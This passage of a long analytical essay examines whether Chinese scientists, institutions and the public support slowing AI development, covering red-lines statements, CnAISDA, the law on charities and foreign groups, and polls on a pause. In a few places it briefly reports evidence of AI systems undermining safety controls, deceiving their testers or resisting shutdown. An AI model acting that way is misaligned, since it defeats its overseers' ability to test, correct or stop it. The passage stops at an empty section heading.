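Several executives of Chinese companies signed the red lines, including Zhang Peng, chief executive of Zhipu (now Z.ai), Li Hang, head of research at ByteDance, and Tian Tian, chief executive of the AI security firm RealAI. The next day the scientists presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials and company heads. According to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, the officials "expressed enthusiasm", which was not a binding commitment.

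The signatories in Venice asked for research into ways of verifying what developers and states claim about safety. This is relevant to the adversary objection, because a government that could check the other side's claims would need to trust it less. The Shanghai dialogue was about evidence that some AI systems already try to "undermine their creators' safety and control efforts", and the scientists again took their conclusions to officials and executives.

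The Future of Life Institute, an American campaigning group, released the much blunter *Statement on Superintelligence* on 22 October 2025. Its signatories called for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. Asia Business Daily's *From AI Scholars to Far-Right Figures* names Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin among them. According to the institute's *Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence Statement* (2025), which covers eight AI companies, Zhang Peng of Zhipu was the only chief executive to have signed. Some staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had also signed, but nobody at DeepSeek or Alibaba Cloud had.

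### The letter of July 2026

On 28 July 2026 employees of leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the American government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Pacing means slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up.

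Staff of Chinese companies almost certainly took no part in the launch. A GitHub user saved a copy of the list of signatories that evening (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*). Of the 1,134 signatories, 1,116 worked for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google or Meta, including those who withheld their names. At least ten of the other 18 worked for Thinking Machines, Inherent, Microsoft or Amazon, so at most eight could have come from a Chinese laboratory. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder who signed, describes the signatories as staff of the major Western laboratories. More people signed later, and Fortune (2026) counted more than 1,200 signatories a day after the launch, but the leaders it names all work for the same four companies.

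It would have been odd if Chinese engineers had signed, because they would have been petitioning a rival foreign government about technology their own employers also build. The comparable act would be a public letter from ByteDance or DeepSeek staff to the Chinese government. Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, have signed safety commitments through the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, which works under the guidance of China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. Zhipu was the only Chinese company among the original signatories of the international commitments made at the Seoul summit in May 2024, and two more joined in 2025.

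### Zeng Yi and the People's Daily commentator

On 12 February 2026 China Daily, the state's English-language newspaper, published *Superintelligence development*, excerpts from an interview that Zeng had given to Peng Fei, a commentator for People's Daily. Zeng argued that developers should not lower safety guardrails for fear of weakening their models. Companies now teach models human values largely by training them on people's judgements of their answers, and he thought this would probably fail with superintelligence. He hoped such a system could develop its own empathy and moral intuition. Countries with advanced AI, he said, had a greater duty to prevent reckless development. He concluded that it was "better to slow down a bit to lay a solid foundation for safety" than to chase quick success and risk something irreversible.

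Many scientists have said as much, but few have said it to a commentator for People's Daily, the newspaper of the Party's Central Committee. Its editors do not print views that the leadership has ruled out, so the interview suggests that in early 2026 a Chinese scientist could publicly recommend slowing down. The editor's note also mentioned, without disapproval, the open letter calling for a temporary ban. By contrast, Pravda, the Soviet equivalent of People's Daily, warned against pacifism at home in 1981.

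The editor's note ends, "The views don't necessarily represent those of China Daily." Newspapers commonly print such disclaimers, and this one doesn't show whether the Party agrees. Because of it, though, foreign readers cannot treat the interview as an announcement of Chinese policy. They also cannot know whose idea the interview was, just as readers in 1986 had no way of knowing that the Soviet Central Committee had ordered a Pravda interview with Velikhov.

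Zeng was careful about whom he addressed. He praised China for coordinating development with safety and said its Global AI Governance Initiative deserved to be promoted worldwide. He did not mention any Chinese laboratory or suggest that China should slow down before others did. The duty he assigned to advanced countries must include China, though readers who preferred to could take it to mean the United States.

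### Their posts, and the making of CnAISDA

All four depend on state institutions. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) write in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, that the presidents of state universities such as Tsinghua are generally Party officials who keep research in line with national aims. Yao is dean of two Tsinghua institutes, and Xi Jinping has praised his scientific work in a public letter. Xue chaired an expert committee of the Ministry of Science and Technology that published ethical norms for AI in 2021. Zeng sits on a national committee on AI governance and directs the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. Abroad they often appear as private individuals. Xue, Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin are on the steering committee of the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026),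 whose contributors state that they speak for themselves, not their institutions.

Yao, Xue and Zeng also helped create the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network of state-linked institutions that presents itself as China's version of other countries' AI safety institutes. Britain and the United States announced the first such institutes, government bodies that test advanced models for dangerous abilities, at Bletchley in November 2023. Some Chinese experts then wanted one too, and several Chinese speakers welcomed the idea when the American physicist Max Tegmark raised it at a conference in Beijing in June 2024. The following month, at a meeting to set economic and social policy for five years, the Party's leaders called for a system to supervise AI safety. Institutions in Beijing and Shanghai began competing for the role of China's institute, and websites claiming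 to represent it appeared. In September Zeng showed a slide at the United Nations about a Chinese "AI Development and Safety Research Network", but nothing official followed for months.

Singer and colleagues date the launch to February 2025, at a side event of the Paris AI Action Summit. The July 2026 edition of MIRI's compilation gave June 2025, the month the Carnegie study appeared, but the October edition gives February. February is certainly right, because Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs now at Tsinghua, wrote about the launch in the South China Morning Post on 12 February.

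Singer and colleagues found in mid-2025 that CnAISDA mainly represented China abroad. It had no separate staff, research teams or budget that they could see, whereas Britain's institute had over 100 staff and £50 million a year. Its address and telephone number were at Tsinghua, and its website was only in English. Its English name puts "safety" before "development", and its Chinese name reverses the order. Fu wrote that the government had supported its creation, but Singer and colleagues could not establish which ministry was involved. CnAISDA did not test models, though some of its members did, including the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. The arrangement suited the government, which gained a voice at international meetings without imposing new duties on Chinese developers or choosing one institution over the others.

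The study still describes CnAISDA as a victory for people who had warned about catastrophic risks since the late 2010s and whose worry seemed sincere. In Paris, CnAISDA's founders presented a document proposing agreed warning levels for AI that could cause a catastrophe or threaten humanity's survival. France and India had just announced their own institutes without discussing whether people could keep control of advanced AI.

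### What they have not said

In the Beijing red lines, the superintelligence call, the London statement and Zeng's interview, none of the four criticises a Chinese laboratory, regulator or plan by name or asks Beijing to slow down alone. The Western signatories of these statements did not name American companies either, and anyone who wants a joint text signed in both Beijing and Berkeley has good reason to leave names out. The staff who signed "Pacing the Frontier" did not ask Washington to slow down alone either, but they published an appeal to their own government, while the Chinese scientists took their red lines to Chinese officials in a private meeting.

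Much of what they signed would also have held China back less than the United States. In March 2023 Zeng signed the open letter calling for a six-month pause on training models more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4. So did Huang Tiejun of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, according to Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, an essay in a newsletter on Chinese AI. American companies were ahead then, so a pause would have helped Chinese laboratories catch up. A prohibition on superintelligence would likewise stop whoever is closest to building it. A Chinese patriot could support both without caring about safety, just as a Soviet patriot could support stopping the American Pershing missiles.

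Other demands would have required something of China. The Beijing red lines require registration by each country's own government, which China could have introduced without a treaty. The call to spend a third of AI research budgets on safety covered government funders, including the Chinese state, which is a very large one. Huang has called for as much investment in dealing with risks as in development, but has said he doubted this was achievable. Zhou Bowen, the director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, has complained that work on safety lags behind work on capabilities, and wants the two to advance at the same rate. Neither man named a company or ministry, but their criticisms apply to China's priorities as well as everyone else's.

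The London statement of April 2026 is the best counterexample. Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) lists Yao and Zhang among the signatories. The signatories expected people with few resources to obtain some state-level cyberattack abilities within a year. They wanted governments and developers to agree, through a "legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone", on thresholds above which a model must be tested and its release delayed. They thought such delays particularly important for open-weight models, which anyone can download and their makers can never recall. China has many of the world's leading developers of such models, so the demand would heavily affect Chinese companies. The signatories also gave the United States and China a particular responsibility for coordination.

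Fu Ying had taken the opposite side in her article on the launch of CnAISDA, arguing against Bengio that open models, though easier to misuse, are transparent, which makes their faults easier to find. The scientists were therefore not simply repeating a position that every well-connected Chinese expert shared. On 27 May Zhang's institute, Tsinghua AIR, posted the whole London statement in Chinese on its website as *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026).

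### Insiders, or scientists pleasing foreign colleagues?

People who think the scientists have influence can cite changes in official language. In April 2025 the Politburo held a study session on AI, and its published summary warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges". In July 2026 Xi told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that countries must keep refining measures "to forestall loss of control". That September the committee that sets China's cybersecurity standards wrote that AI had shown a trend towards recursive self-improvement, and discussed reports of models that deceive their testers or resist being shut down. Yao, Zeng and Huang had warned of such dangers years earlier.

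The advisers' influence is hard to trace. Xi said in 2026 that laws and monitoring should ensure AI was "always under human control". Xue's committee had used almost the same words in its ethical norms five years earlier. The wording may have reached Xi from an adviser, or it may have come from a ministry and Xue had lent it his name. Officials could also have learned about deceptive models from Anthropic's and OpenAI's reports, without help from Tsinghua.

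The government has also done less than it has said. Singer and colleagues think it backed CnAISDA mainly to take part in global discussions, and that its immediate priority was economic growth. MIRI's compilation supports this view, though it was made for the opposite purpose. None of the Chinese officials it quotes offers to slow AI development. China's ambassador to the United Nations came closest when he said in 2023 that people must be able "to press the stop button at critical moments", but he was talking about control over AI systems, which a country can want while building them as fast as possible.

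Some doubt that the warnings reflect a real debate in China. In June 2025 Thomas Mahnken, of the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments in Washington, told a congressional hearing that he suspected there was "no parallel conversation" there about the risks. A milder view is that Chinese scientists say what their foreign colleagues want to hear because it brings them invitations and a reputation for foresight. CnAISDA's English-only website and the word order of its name fit this explanation.

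The Logogram essay takes seriously the suspicion that these warnings are insincere. Scientists in China generally keep quiet about beliefs that contradict Party guidelines, and sometimes they repeat a message under instruction. The essay finds that some may discuss safety largely to join a global class of technical visionaries, especially if their interest is recent and shallow. But its main sources are in Chinese, and many are speeches to entirely Chinese audiences that nobody promoted abroad, so they were probably not meant to deceive foreigners. These sources come from Huang, Zhou and Zhang Bo, a founder of AI research in China, so they are only indirect evidence about Yao, Xue, Zhang Ya-Qin and Zeng.

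Huang's interest seems long-standing, but he doesn't seem to have a fixed position on policy. In 2015 he wrote about machines that might surpass the human brain and improve themselves, admitting that nobody knew whether people would meet "angels or devils". He signed the pause letter in 2023, but two years later he compared AI to a spear and argued for building stronger shields rather than blunting it. His academy has produced little safety research, while Zhou's laboratory has produced a lot, including much of China's best work on testing models for dangerous abilities. Zhang Bo said in 2022 that people had already lost control of machines whose intelligence was still rudimentary. He is also chief scientist of RealAI, which sells protection for AI systems.

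Yao spoke more plainly than most of his Western colleagues do, and he did so in China. At the 2024 World AI Conference in Shanghai he said of AI that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated". Scientists who only wanted to please foreigners could have kept such remarks for meetings in Oxford and Venice. The Chinese scientists who give these warnings probably mean them, and the state probably allows the warnings because a reputation for caution is useful to China. Velikhov was in the same position when he argued against Reagan's missile defences, since his case was sound and also served the Soviet government.

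If the state gains from the warnings, foreigners learn little about its intentions from them, however sincere the scientists are. Velikhov's channel provided better evidence when he took Americans to the Krasnoyarsk radar, which Moscow could have kept closed to them. To do the same, the Chinese scientists would have to share something Beijing could have kept secret, most obviously the results of dangerous-capability tests on Chinese models. Singer and colleagues found that the quality and nature of such tests by CnAISDA's members were sometimes unclear.

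## Room for independent AI campaigning in China

The Chinese scientists took their proposals to officials in private, and Western critics of an AI slowdown tend to assume that nobody in China campaigns for one in public.

Mainland China appears to have no independent campaign to slow or stop AI. A search of English-language news, specialist newsletters on Chinese AI and a smaller amount of Chinese press and university writing found no group, petition, street protest or open letter there calling for either. The search did not systematically cover WeChat, Weibo or other Chinese platforms, where censors can remove a petition within hours, and colleagues may pass one around without posting it. A small campaign could therefore exist unreported, but Western campaigners could hardly point to it when asked about Beijing.

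Nathan Labenz, who hosts the American podcast *The Cognitive Revolution*, spent two weeks in China in July 2026 talking to researchers, company leaders and residents. The podcast's *Nathan Goes to China* largely argues for taking Chinese safety work seriously, but he found no equivalent of the small American nonprofits where nearly all Western work on AI safety began. In China, university staff do this work. One professor who had published extensively on AI safety told him that colleagues did not swap estimates of the chance of catastrophe over lunch, and that they did not read *AI 2027*, a well-known American scenario of runaway AI, because it was "too political".

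The research group Concordia AI published twelve items in its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, between late May and the end of October 2026. Their headlines mention expert drafts of an AI law, a new safety department at ByteDance and "Pacing the Frontier", but no Chinese campaign.

*1100名AI巨头员工联名上书，要求美国放慢AI发展速度* (2026), a report on the Phoenix news site (凤凰网), covers the American letter of July 2026, in which 1,100 employees of large AI companies petitioned Washington to slow AI development. The four companies it names are American. The report also includes the letter's warning that AI might advance beyond people's ability to understand or control it. Chinese readers could therefore learn from an ordinary news site that engineers abroad were asking their government to slow down.

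Campaigns of this kind are small even where they are legal. In early 2026 protesters marched past the London offices of OpenAI, Meta and Google in what Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* calls the biggest AI protest yet held in Britain. About 300 people attended at the peak, and the organisers counted 500 over the day. A Chinese movement of the same size relative to population would have about 10,000 people, enough to attract attention.

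One of the organisers was PauseAI, an international group founded in 2023 to call for a pause in developing the most advanced AI. On the question of China, PauseAI says on its website that Beijing would have to sign the treaty the group wants, and should welcome one that reliably stopped everyone else. This argument relies on the Chinese government's interests and does not depend on there being a Chinese PauseAI.

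### Registering a group

China's constitution, like the Soviet one, promises freedom of speech, assembly and association. Under the State Council's regulations on social organisations, people in Beijing who wanted to use these freedoms to found a society for slower AI would first need a sponsor. The sponsor must be a government department or a body the government has authorised to supervise the field, and it answers for the society's conduct afterwards. If the sponsor agreed, the founders could apply to the civil affairs authorities, who require at least fifty members, a fixed address, full-time staff and, for a national society, 100,000 yuan (about $14,000). The authorities may refuse if a similar society already exists in the area. If the founders went ahead without registering, the authorities could ban the group and confiscate its property.

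Campaigners who tried to register an independent AI society in China would probably fail at the first step, finding an official sponsor. The ministries that know most about AI are responsible for promoting or regulating it, and an official who sponsored the society would be vouching for people who thought his ministry was moving too fast. The Trust Group met the same obstacle in 1982, when it asked the Moscow city council to register it. Organisers of a public march would also need police permission, which they must request at least five days ahead.

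A registered society that wanted donations would come under the Charity Law of 2016. According to an October 2026 study in ChinaTalk, the government wrote the law after years of corruption scandals, inconsistent rules and official unease about grassroots groups. Charities must register, disclose their finances and accept supervision. Article 4 now places charity work "under the leadership of the Communist Party of China". The law gave private donors tax incentives and a clear legal position. Beijing wanted their money for schools, hospitals and poor households, but did not want them to set their own agenda.

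The founders might then look abroad for money, as many Chinese nonprofits once did. A second 2016 law, on foreign non-governmental organisations, requires foreign nonprofits to register an office in China or work through an approved Chinese partner. The police run this system, and the law bars foreign groups from engaging in or funding political activity. PauseAI therefore could not simply open a Beijing branch or send a grant to sympathisers there. If a Chinese group quietly took PauseAI's money, the authorities could easily accuse it of serving foreign interests, much as Soviet officials said the Trust Group worked for the CIA.

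### The money

The law on foreign groups had a large effect. Shawn Shieh, a researcher at the British charity ODI, found that many Chinese nonprofits had received 80 to 90% of their funding from abroad, but that in the years after the law, 80 to 90% came from Chinese sources. These shares don't show how much money the groups lost. Foreign donors may also have been leaving because China was growing richer. Still, such a large reversal within a few years is hard to explain without the law.

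Chinese donors did not fill the gap for unusual causes. Chinese charities received about $21 billion in 2023, or about $15 per person. American charities received $557 billion, 27 times as much and more than $1,600 per person. ChinaTalk counts 539 Chinese billionaires with $2.2 trillion and 989 American ones with $8.4 trillion, less than four times as much, so a shortage of rich people does not explain the difference. Distrust of charities explains some of it, and a 2011 scandal over a woman called Guo Meimei made that distrust much worse.

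The source of donations probably matters more to campaigners than the total. Companies supplied 77% of Chinese donations in 2023 and individuals 22%. In the United States, individuals gave 67%, foundations 19% and companies 7%. An individual can support an idea that everybody else finds absurd, and Western AI safety began with funding from a few such donors. A Chinese company needs the goodwill of officials, so it has a strong incentive to choose causes they already approve of. Health received 37% of Chinese donations, education 25% and scientific research about 10%.

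The study estimates that Western philanthropists spend $250 million to $600 million a year on AI safety. The lower figure is about an eighth of what Chinese donors gave to all scientific research in 2023. The range is wide and is the writer's own estimate, but even a tenth of that money would transform the Chinese field. The writer, who used to live in Beijing, met many talented people there who would have liked to work on AI safety full-time. Apart from poorly funded doctoral programmes and a few jobs, they could pursue it only as a hobby.

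### Who does work on AI safety

The government pays for the largest institutions, and none of them works mainly on safety. The Shanghai AI Laboratory comes closest, producing about a tenth of the papers in Concordia's database of Chinese research on the safety of advanced AI, but it also releases its own InternLM models. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence trains models too. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) is a large think tank under the industry ministry, which promotes AI. At each institution, safety researchers compete with other departments for money and staff.

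Researchers at these institutions can say that AI is dangerous, but they avoid asking whether China should build it more slowly. In 2024 Zhou Bowen, the Shanghai laboratory's director, called his goal of equal progress in safety and capability the "45-degree line". Labenz found that few people in the field dispute that China is now below the line, with safety behind capability. China could reach the line by speeding up its safety work or slowing its capability work, and the Shanghai laboratory continues to release models. Zhou also chairs the AI safety working group in TC260, the committee that sets China's cybersecurity standards, which gives him more influence over Chinese rules than any outside campaigner could expect to have.

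According to Concordia's newsletter, AI Safety in China, a CAICT report gave self-awareness and loss of control in advanced AI "medium-low priority" because they were unlikely to happen soon, although they would be very severe. The newsletter also reports that foreign safety tests focus on the dangers of the most advanced models, while Chinese tests mostly check whether a model complies with Chinese laws, policies and values.

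That checking supports a small industry. A company that launches a generative AI service able to influence public opinion or mobilise people must first file it with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. ChinaTalk's *Making Money in Chinese AI Safety* describes a safety report of more than 100 pages, a list of at least 10,000 blocked terms, and thousands of test questions that the model must answer or refuse correctly. The model must not explain what happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989. More than 6,000 filings have succeeded.

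For the article, a writer posed as a student with a new company and asked sellers on the shopping site Taobao to prepare the papers for the regulator. They quoted 15,000 to 80,000 yuan (about $2,000 to $11,000), and one promised a full refund if the regulator refused. Larger firms such as RealAI and BotSmart also test models for weaknesses and monitor them after launch. BotSmart advertises tests of "ideological alignment". AI companies pay all these firms to get products approved, so the firms have no interest in a campaign to stop launches. Some of their staff do care about larger dangers such as loss of control, on which RealAI publishes research.

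Concordia AI is the most independent of the organisations that work on the subject. Carnegie Council's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) calls it independent. SCAI's *Brian Tse* (2025), a page on a Singapore government website, describes it as a Beijing-based social enterprise, and it also has a base in Singapore. Tse, its founder, is also affiliated with the Centre for the Governance of AI. The group's funding is less clear. A social enterprise can sell services as well as take grants, and ChinaTalk's October study says China's independent safety organisations are generally "thinly staffed or financially opaque".

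Concordia publishes some unwelcome results in Chinese on the open internet, apparently without trouble. Its risk monitor scores 47 advanced models on their capabilities and safeguards in areas such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, and Chinese models do worse than those of OpenAI and Anthropic. In May 2026 it reported that safeguards against misuse were improving but safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August it announced that its risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold.

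Many Chinese models are open-weight, so an independent group can test them without access to state secrets or an official's permission. The Trust Group could not have checked missiles this way. But an independent group cannot see the models that companies are still training, where a secret breach of an agreed limit would happen.

Concordia reports and advises but does not campaign. It wrote a framework for managing the risks of advanced AI with the Shanghai AI Laboratory, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, and holds a forum at the state's annual AI conference in Shanghai, where Zhou and Xue Lan spoke in 2026. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI*, an interview from October 2025, Tse describes China's approach as pragmatic and focused on using AI in the economy. The headlines from 2026 include no call on Beijing for a slowdown and no criticism of a Chinese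 ministry. Concordia would risk losing its forum and partners if it published either. It is more independent than Yuri Zhukov's committee was because it chooses its own subjects, but it puts less pressure on its government than the Trust Group did.

### The official peace association

The Chinese People's Association for Peace and Disarmament, founded in 1985, is the Chinese body closest in form to the Soviet Peace Committee. It presents itself abroad as a non-governmental organisation but works with the Party's International Department, the Chinese equivalent of the department that Boris Ponomarev ran in Moscow. It has dealt mainly with nuclear weapons and foreign peace groups. It is uncertain whether it has taken a position on AI. English-language accounts of China's AI debate don't describe it as taking part, but confirming that it has been silent would require a proper search of its Chinese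 statements.

On AI, Beijing prefers to have experts represent it abroad, through CnAISDA and the international dialogues, and has not sent anyone like Zhukov to court foreign protesters. This is a little surprising, because protests outside OpenAI's offices could hold back China's main rival. But the American call for a slowdown in September 2026 came from company heads, one of whom also wanted tighter controls on Chinese developers, and Chinese state media called it "self-serving", according to The Straits Times' *Chinese state media dismisses ‘self-serving’ AI slowdown call*.

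### An engineer's regrets

Individuals in China can say a good deal about the AI race if they do not organise. On 13 September 2026 Liu Shengyu, an engineer at DeepSeek, published a long post on his WeChat blog. PKUSC's *Liu Shengyu*, a page of Peking University's student supercomputing team, lists him as a former captain. He writes kernels, the small programs that carry out a model's calculations on a chip, and loves the work. He expected AI-written kernels to match or surpass his within six months or a year.

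ChinaTalk translated parts of the post. Liu imagined that society might move towards communism, with high living standards for everybody, or towards the world of the video game *Cyberpunk 2077*, with a few technology companies in control and only a tiny minority able to use the best AI. After a sentence about communism he broke off, explaining, "I'm worried this won't clear the censors otherwise." The joke shows that he feared trouble for speculating about communism, though he wrote freely about AI destroying his profession.

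Liu had thought about slowing down. But if he slacked off, or even sabotaged the training of a model, other companies' models would improve anyway and end his career in the same way. "I have no choice but to join the cruel arms race, too," he concluded. This is the adversary objection again, applied to rival companies. A limit on every company would answer it. Only governments could impose one, but he does not ask for that in the published extracts. He wanted the most advanced AI to be open and cheap for everyone, which he thought DeepSeek could help to achieve. He thought permanent control by Anthropic would be as grave as Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies.

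The post was still online five days later. The technology sites Huxiu and 36Kr and the state-owned Yicai covered it sympathetically. DeepSeek did not comment publicly or ask Liu to take it down. Commenters mostly agreed with him, and some called Dario Amodei's warnings alarmist. Liu was attacking an American company, and the authorities might have been less tolerant of a similar post about Chinese ones. His readers sympathised with his regret about the race and concluded that China should not leave the technology to Americans.

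### Repression, poverty or disbelief

Westerners often attribute the lack of an independent AI campaign in China to repression, and organisers there have good reason to be afraid. On 21 August 2026 a Hong Kong court convicted two former organisers of the city's annual vigils for the victims of the Tiananmen crackdown of inciting others to overthrow the Communist Party's leadership, according to AP's *2 organizers of Hong Kong's Tiananmen vigils convicted in national security case* (2026). A group that asked for safer AI would be far less provocative. But in 2015 the police detained five women for 37 days for planning to hand out stickers against sexual harassment on public transport, which the government also claimed to oppose. Sharing the state's declared aims did not protect them, just as it had not protected the Trust Group. Three weeks after the Hong Kong verdict, Chen Yixin, the minister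 of state security, published an article on AI in which he treated the regime's political security as paramount.

There is no known case of anyone in China being punished for calling for slower AI development. News of Soviet repression got out even from labour camps, and news of Chinese political trials gets out too. If the police had stopped people from campaigning on AI, at least one case would probably be known. Either fear keeps people from trying, or few want to. The subject itself is not forbidden, since a People's Daily commentator interviewed Zeng Yi about slowing AI development, but the police have more to fear from people who organise.

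ChinaTalk's October study gives lack of money as the main explanation and calls the bottleneck "not ideological but material". This explanation works well for research, because people who care about AI risk but need a salary will take other jobs, and after ten years the field has few experienced people. It works less well for campaigning, which needs little money. The Trust Group worked from its members' flats, and a petition to the National People's Congress would cost almost nothing.

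Money still matters indirectly, because campaigners need arguments and people who have spent years on them. Western protesters took their arguments from researchers whom a few rich patrons had funded long before the subject was respectable. In China, state institutions and universities hire such researchers after the state has decided that the subject matters, and the researchers then have positions to protect. Much of the shortage of funding is also political, because the government cut off foreign donors and steers Chinese ones. Labenz suggests another reason why even companies avoid the subject. He was led to think that setting standards is the government's job and that a company publishing its own would be overstepping.

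Perhaps few Chinese people think AI is dangerous enough to need slowing, though this is no longer simply true of officials and AI company heads. In 2025, TC260's safety framework warned that criminals could use open models to train malicious ones and that demand for traditional labour would fall significantly (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). The next version, in September 2026, called for vigilance in case the speed and direction of AI development came to "exceed human anticipation and control". *中美应共同推进人工智能安全建设* (Xiao, 2026), an article by a Tsinghua security expert, notes that the heads of DeepSeek and Zhipu have begun to talk publicly about safety testing and artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most mental work.

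Chinese experts who accept the danger may still oppose slowing AI development. In December 2026 a panel in Hong Kong agreed that the industry was already dealing with recursive self-improvement, according to Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*. But Gao Wen, who sits on the state's strategic advisory committee on AI, said that "development is paramount". He would restrict only systems able to exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals. Gong Ke, who runs a state-backed institute for AI strategy, wanted evidence and the market to set the pace rather than powerful figures with vested interests. He also called for mandatory accident reporting. Both men advise the government and may have been following its line, but Liu's readers held similar views without being asked for a policy.

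If the government lifted its restrictions, China would probably get something like the London march, with a few hundred or a few thousand people, and not a mass movement. The Kazakh movement against nuclear tests grew quickly because people living near the site had seen their neighbours fall ill. AI has not yet given the Chinese public a comparable grievance, although workers have protested locally over jobs. The laws on associations and foreign money are enough to prevent a campaign the size of the London march. Without those laws, disbelief would still keep it from growing much larger, because many people distrust the Americans who propose a slowdown and are enthusiastic about the technology.

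The Chinese government has also slowed its AI companies without pressure from an independent campaign. Labenz recounts that for about six months in 2023, companies with chatbots ready for release could not launch them while regulators wrote the rules. Chinese companies complied with the delay, which applied to public services and not to the training of models. The rules were largely about what chatbots might say.

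## What the Chinese public thinks about AI

Pollsters have often asked Chinese people whether AI is useful, but hardly ever whether anyone should slow it down. The common claim that the Chinese public is enthusiastic about AI rests almost entirely on answers about whether it is useful.

### The optimistic majority

The best-known figure comes from the polling company Ipsos, which runs a yearly survey on AI. Between 21 March and 4 April 2025, it asked 23,216 adults in 30 countries whether they agreed that products and services using AI have more benefits than drawbacks, and 59% did overall. The Chinese results appear in the *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly compilation from Stanford University's AI institute, HAI. Qian, in *China's AI optimism isn't what it seems*, puts the Chinese share at more than 85% and the American share at less than 45%.

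Older numbers are consistent with this. In 2022 Ipsos found that 78% of Chinese respondents saw more benefits than drawbacks in AI, the highest share in any country, compared with 35% of Americans. Stanford HAI reports that the Chinese share rose nine points between 2022 and 2025, which would put it at 87%. It notes that Ipsos supplied the 2025 Chinese data but may not have included them in its published reports, which would make them harder to check.

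More than 80% of the Chinese respondents expected AI to change their lives profoundly within three to five years, and 78% expected it to save them time, compared with 56% worldwide. Excitement was highest in China and Indonesia. Fewer than half of the Chinese respondents said AI products made them nervous, but Ipsos asked about excitement and nervousness separately, so a person could report both.

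In another survey, published in 2025, the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG questioned 48,340 people in 47 countries about AI at work. (Qian credits the University of Queensland.) In China, 73% were willing to trust AI systems' output and share information with them, and 88% used AI intentionally. Both shares were around half among Americans. These answers measure willingness to use AI as a tool, not opinions on whether companies should build systems more intelligent than any human.

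State media publicise such numbers abroad. On 6 September 2026, Xinhua's *Why do Chinese take a more optimistic view of AI?* (2026) reported that 69% of Chinese people thought AI's benefits outweighed its risks. It suggested that this was because of AI's practical benefits, stronger legal safeguards and a society used to rapid change. The agency did not name the survey. The 69% figure is well below Ipsos's, but without the wording and the sample it is unclear whether opinion had cooled or the pollster had asked about "risks" instead of "drawbacks".

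The samples are another weakness. The Melbourne researchers surveyed people online, and Stanford HAI warns that online surveys in emerging economies can include too many young, urban and educated people. The Melbourne researchers say the differences between countries remain after they control for age and education. This supports the ranking of countries, but the samples still leave out people who are not online, who in China are mostly old or rural.

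### Two polls about a pause

In April 2024 two researchers surveyed 1,028 students, 510 at Tsinghua University and 518 at Peking University (Corvino and Li 2024, in *Survey*). They recruited through each university's "Treehole", an online forum that only its current students can enter, and paid each participant between 3 and 20 yuan. They asked whether respondents would support pausing the development of large-scale AI systems worldwide for at least six months. About 35% agreed, 43% disagreed, and 21% were neutral or unsure.

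Americans were much more supportive of a pause in 2023. When the polling company YouGov asked a similar question that year, 58 to 61% supported a pause, depending on the wording, and 19 to 23% opposed it. The research group Rethink Priorities found 51% for and 25% against. But the American polls surveyed adults in general, soon after the March 2023 open letter that proposed the pause. The Chinese poll was taken a year later among students at two elite universities, many of whom could expect good careers in technology, so a poll at an American engineering school would have been a fairer comparison.

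Zeng Yi's Center for Long-Term AI in Beijing had polled a Chinese sample on the question earlier. It found that 27.4% supported a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, and 5.65% supported a six-month pause in all research on large AI models. If nobody chose both answers, the two groups add up to about a third, close to the students' 35%. Zeng had signed the open letter, so his centre had no reason to understate the support.

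Pollsters do not seem to have asked a Chinese sample about a pause since these two polls, which predate the incidents and warnings of 2025 and 2026. Opinion may have changed a good deal. Both polls also concerned a temporary pause, and respondents might answer quite differently if asked about the prohibition on superintelligence that Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin backed in 2025.

### What the students feared

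Half of the students Corvino and Li surveyed thought that AI would one day be more intelligent than people, and a third did not. Only 17% worried that AI could eventually threaten the human race, while 64% did not. In the YouGov poll, 44% of Americans thought it very or somewhat likely that AI would cause human extinction. When the students ranked possible causes of extinction, AI that did not share human aims came last, after nuclear war, natural disaster, climate change and pandemics.

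That ranking is easy to overinterpret, because people may rank AI below nuclear war and still want governments to be careful with it. American adults also ranked AI last when Rethink Priorities asked them nearly the same question, although twice as many of them supported a pause as opposed one.

Among the students, 35% supported a pause but only 17% worried about a threat to humanity, so at least half of those who supported a pause must have had some other reason. Privacy may have been one, since 27% of the students chose surveillance or loss of privacy as the AI risk that concerned them most, more than chose any other risk. Existential risk came second by first choices, but third, behind misinformation, when the researchers counted the whole rankings.

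About 85% agreed that the Chinese government should regulate AI, and 6% disagreed. Nearly 61% disagreed that AI would be developed safely without cooperation between China and the United States, while 26% agreed. Students who doubt that AI will be developed safely without this cooperation have a reason to want an agreement with Washington, but the researchers did not ask about one, or about whether China should stop if the United States did not.

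### Answers that people may hide

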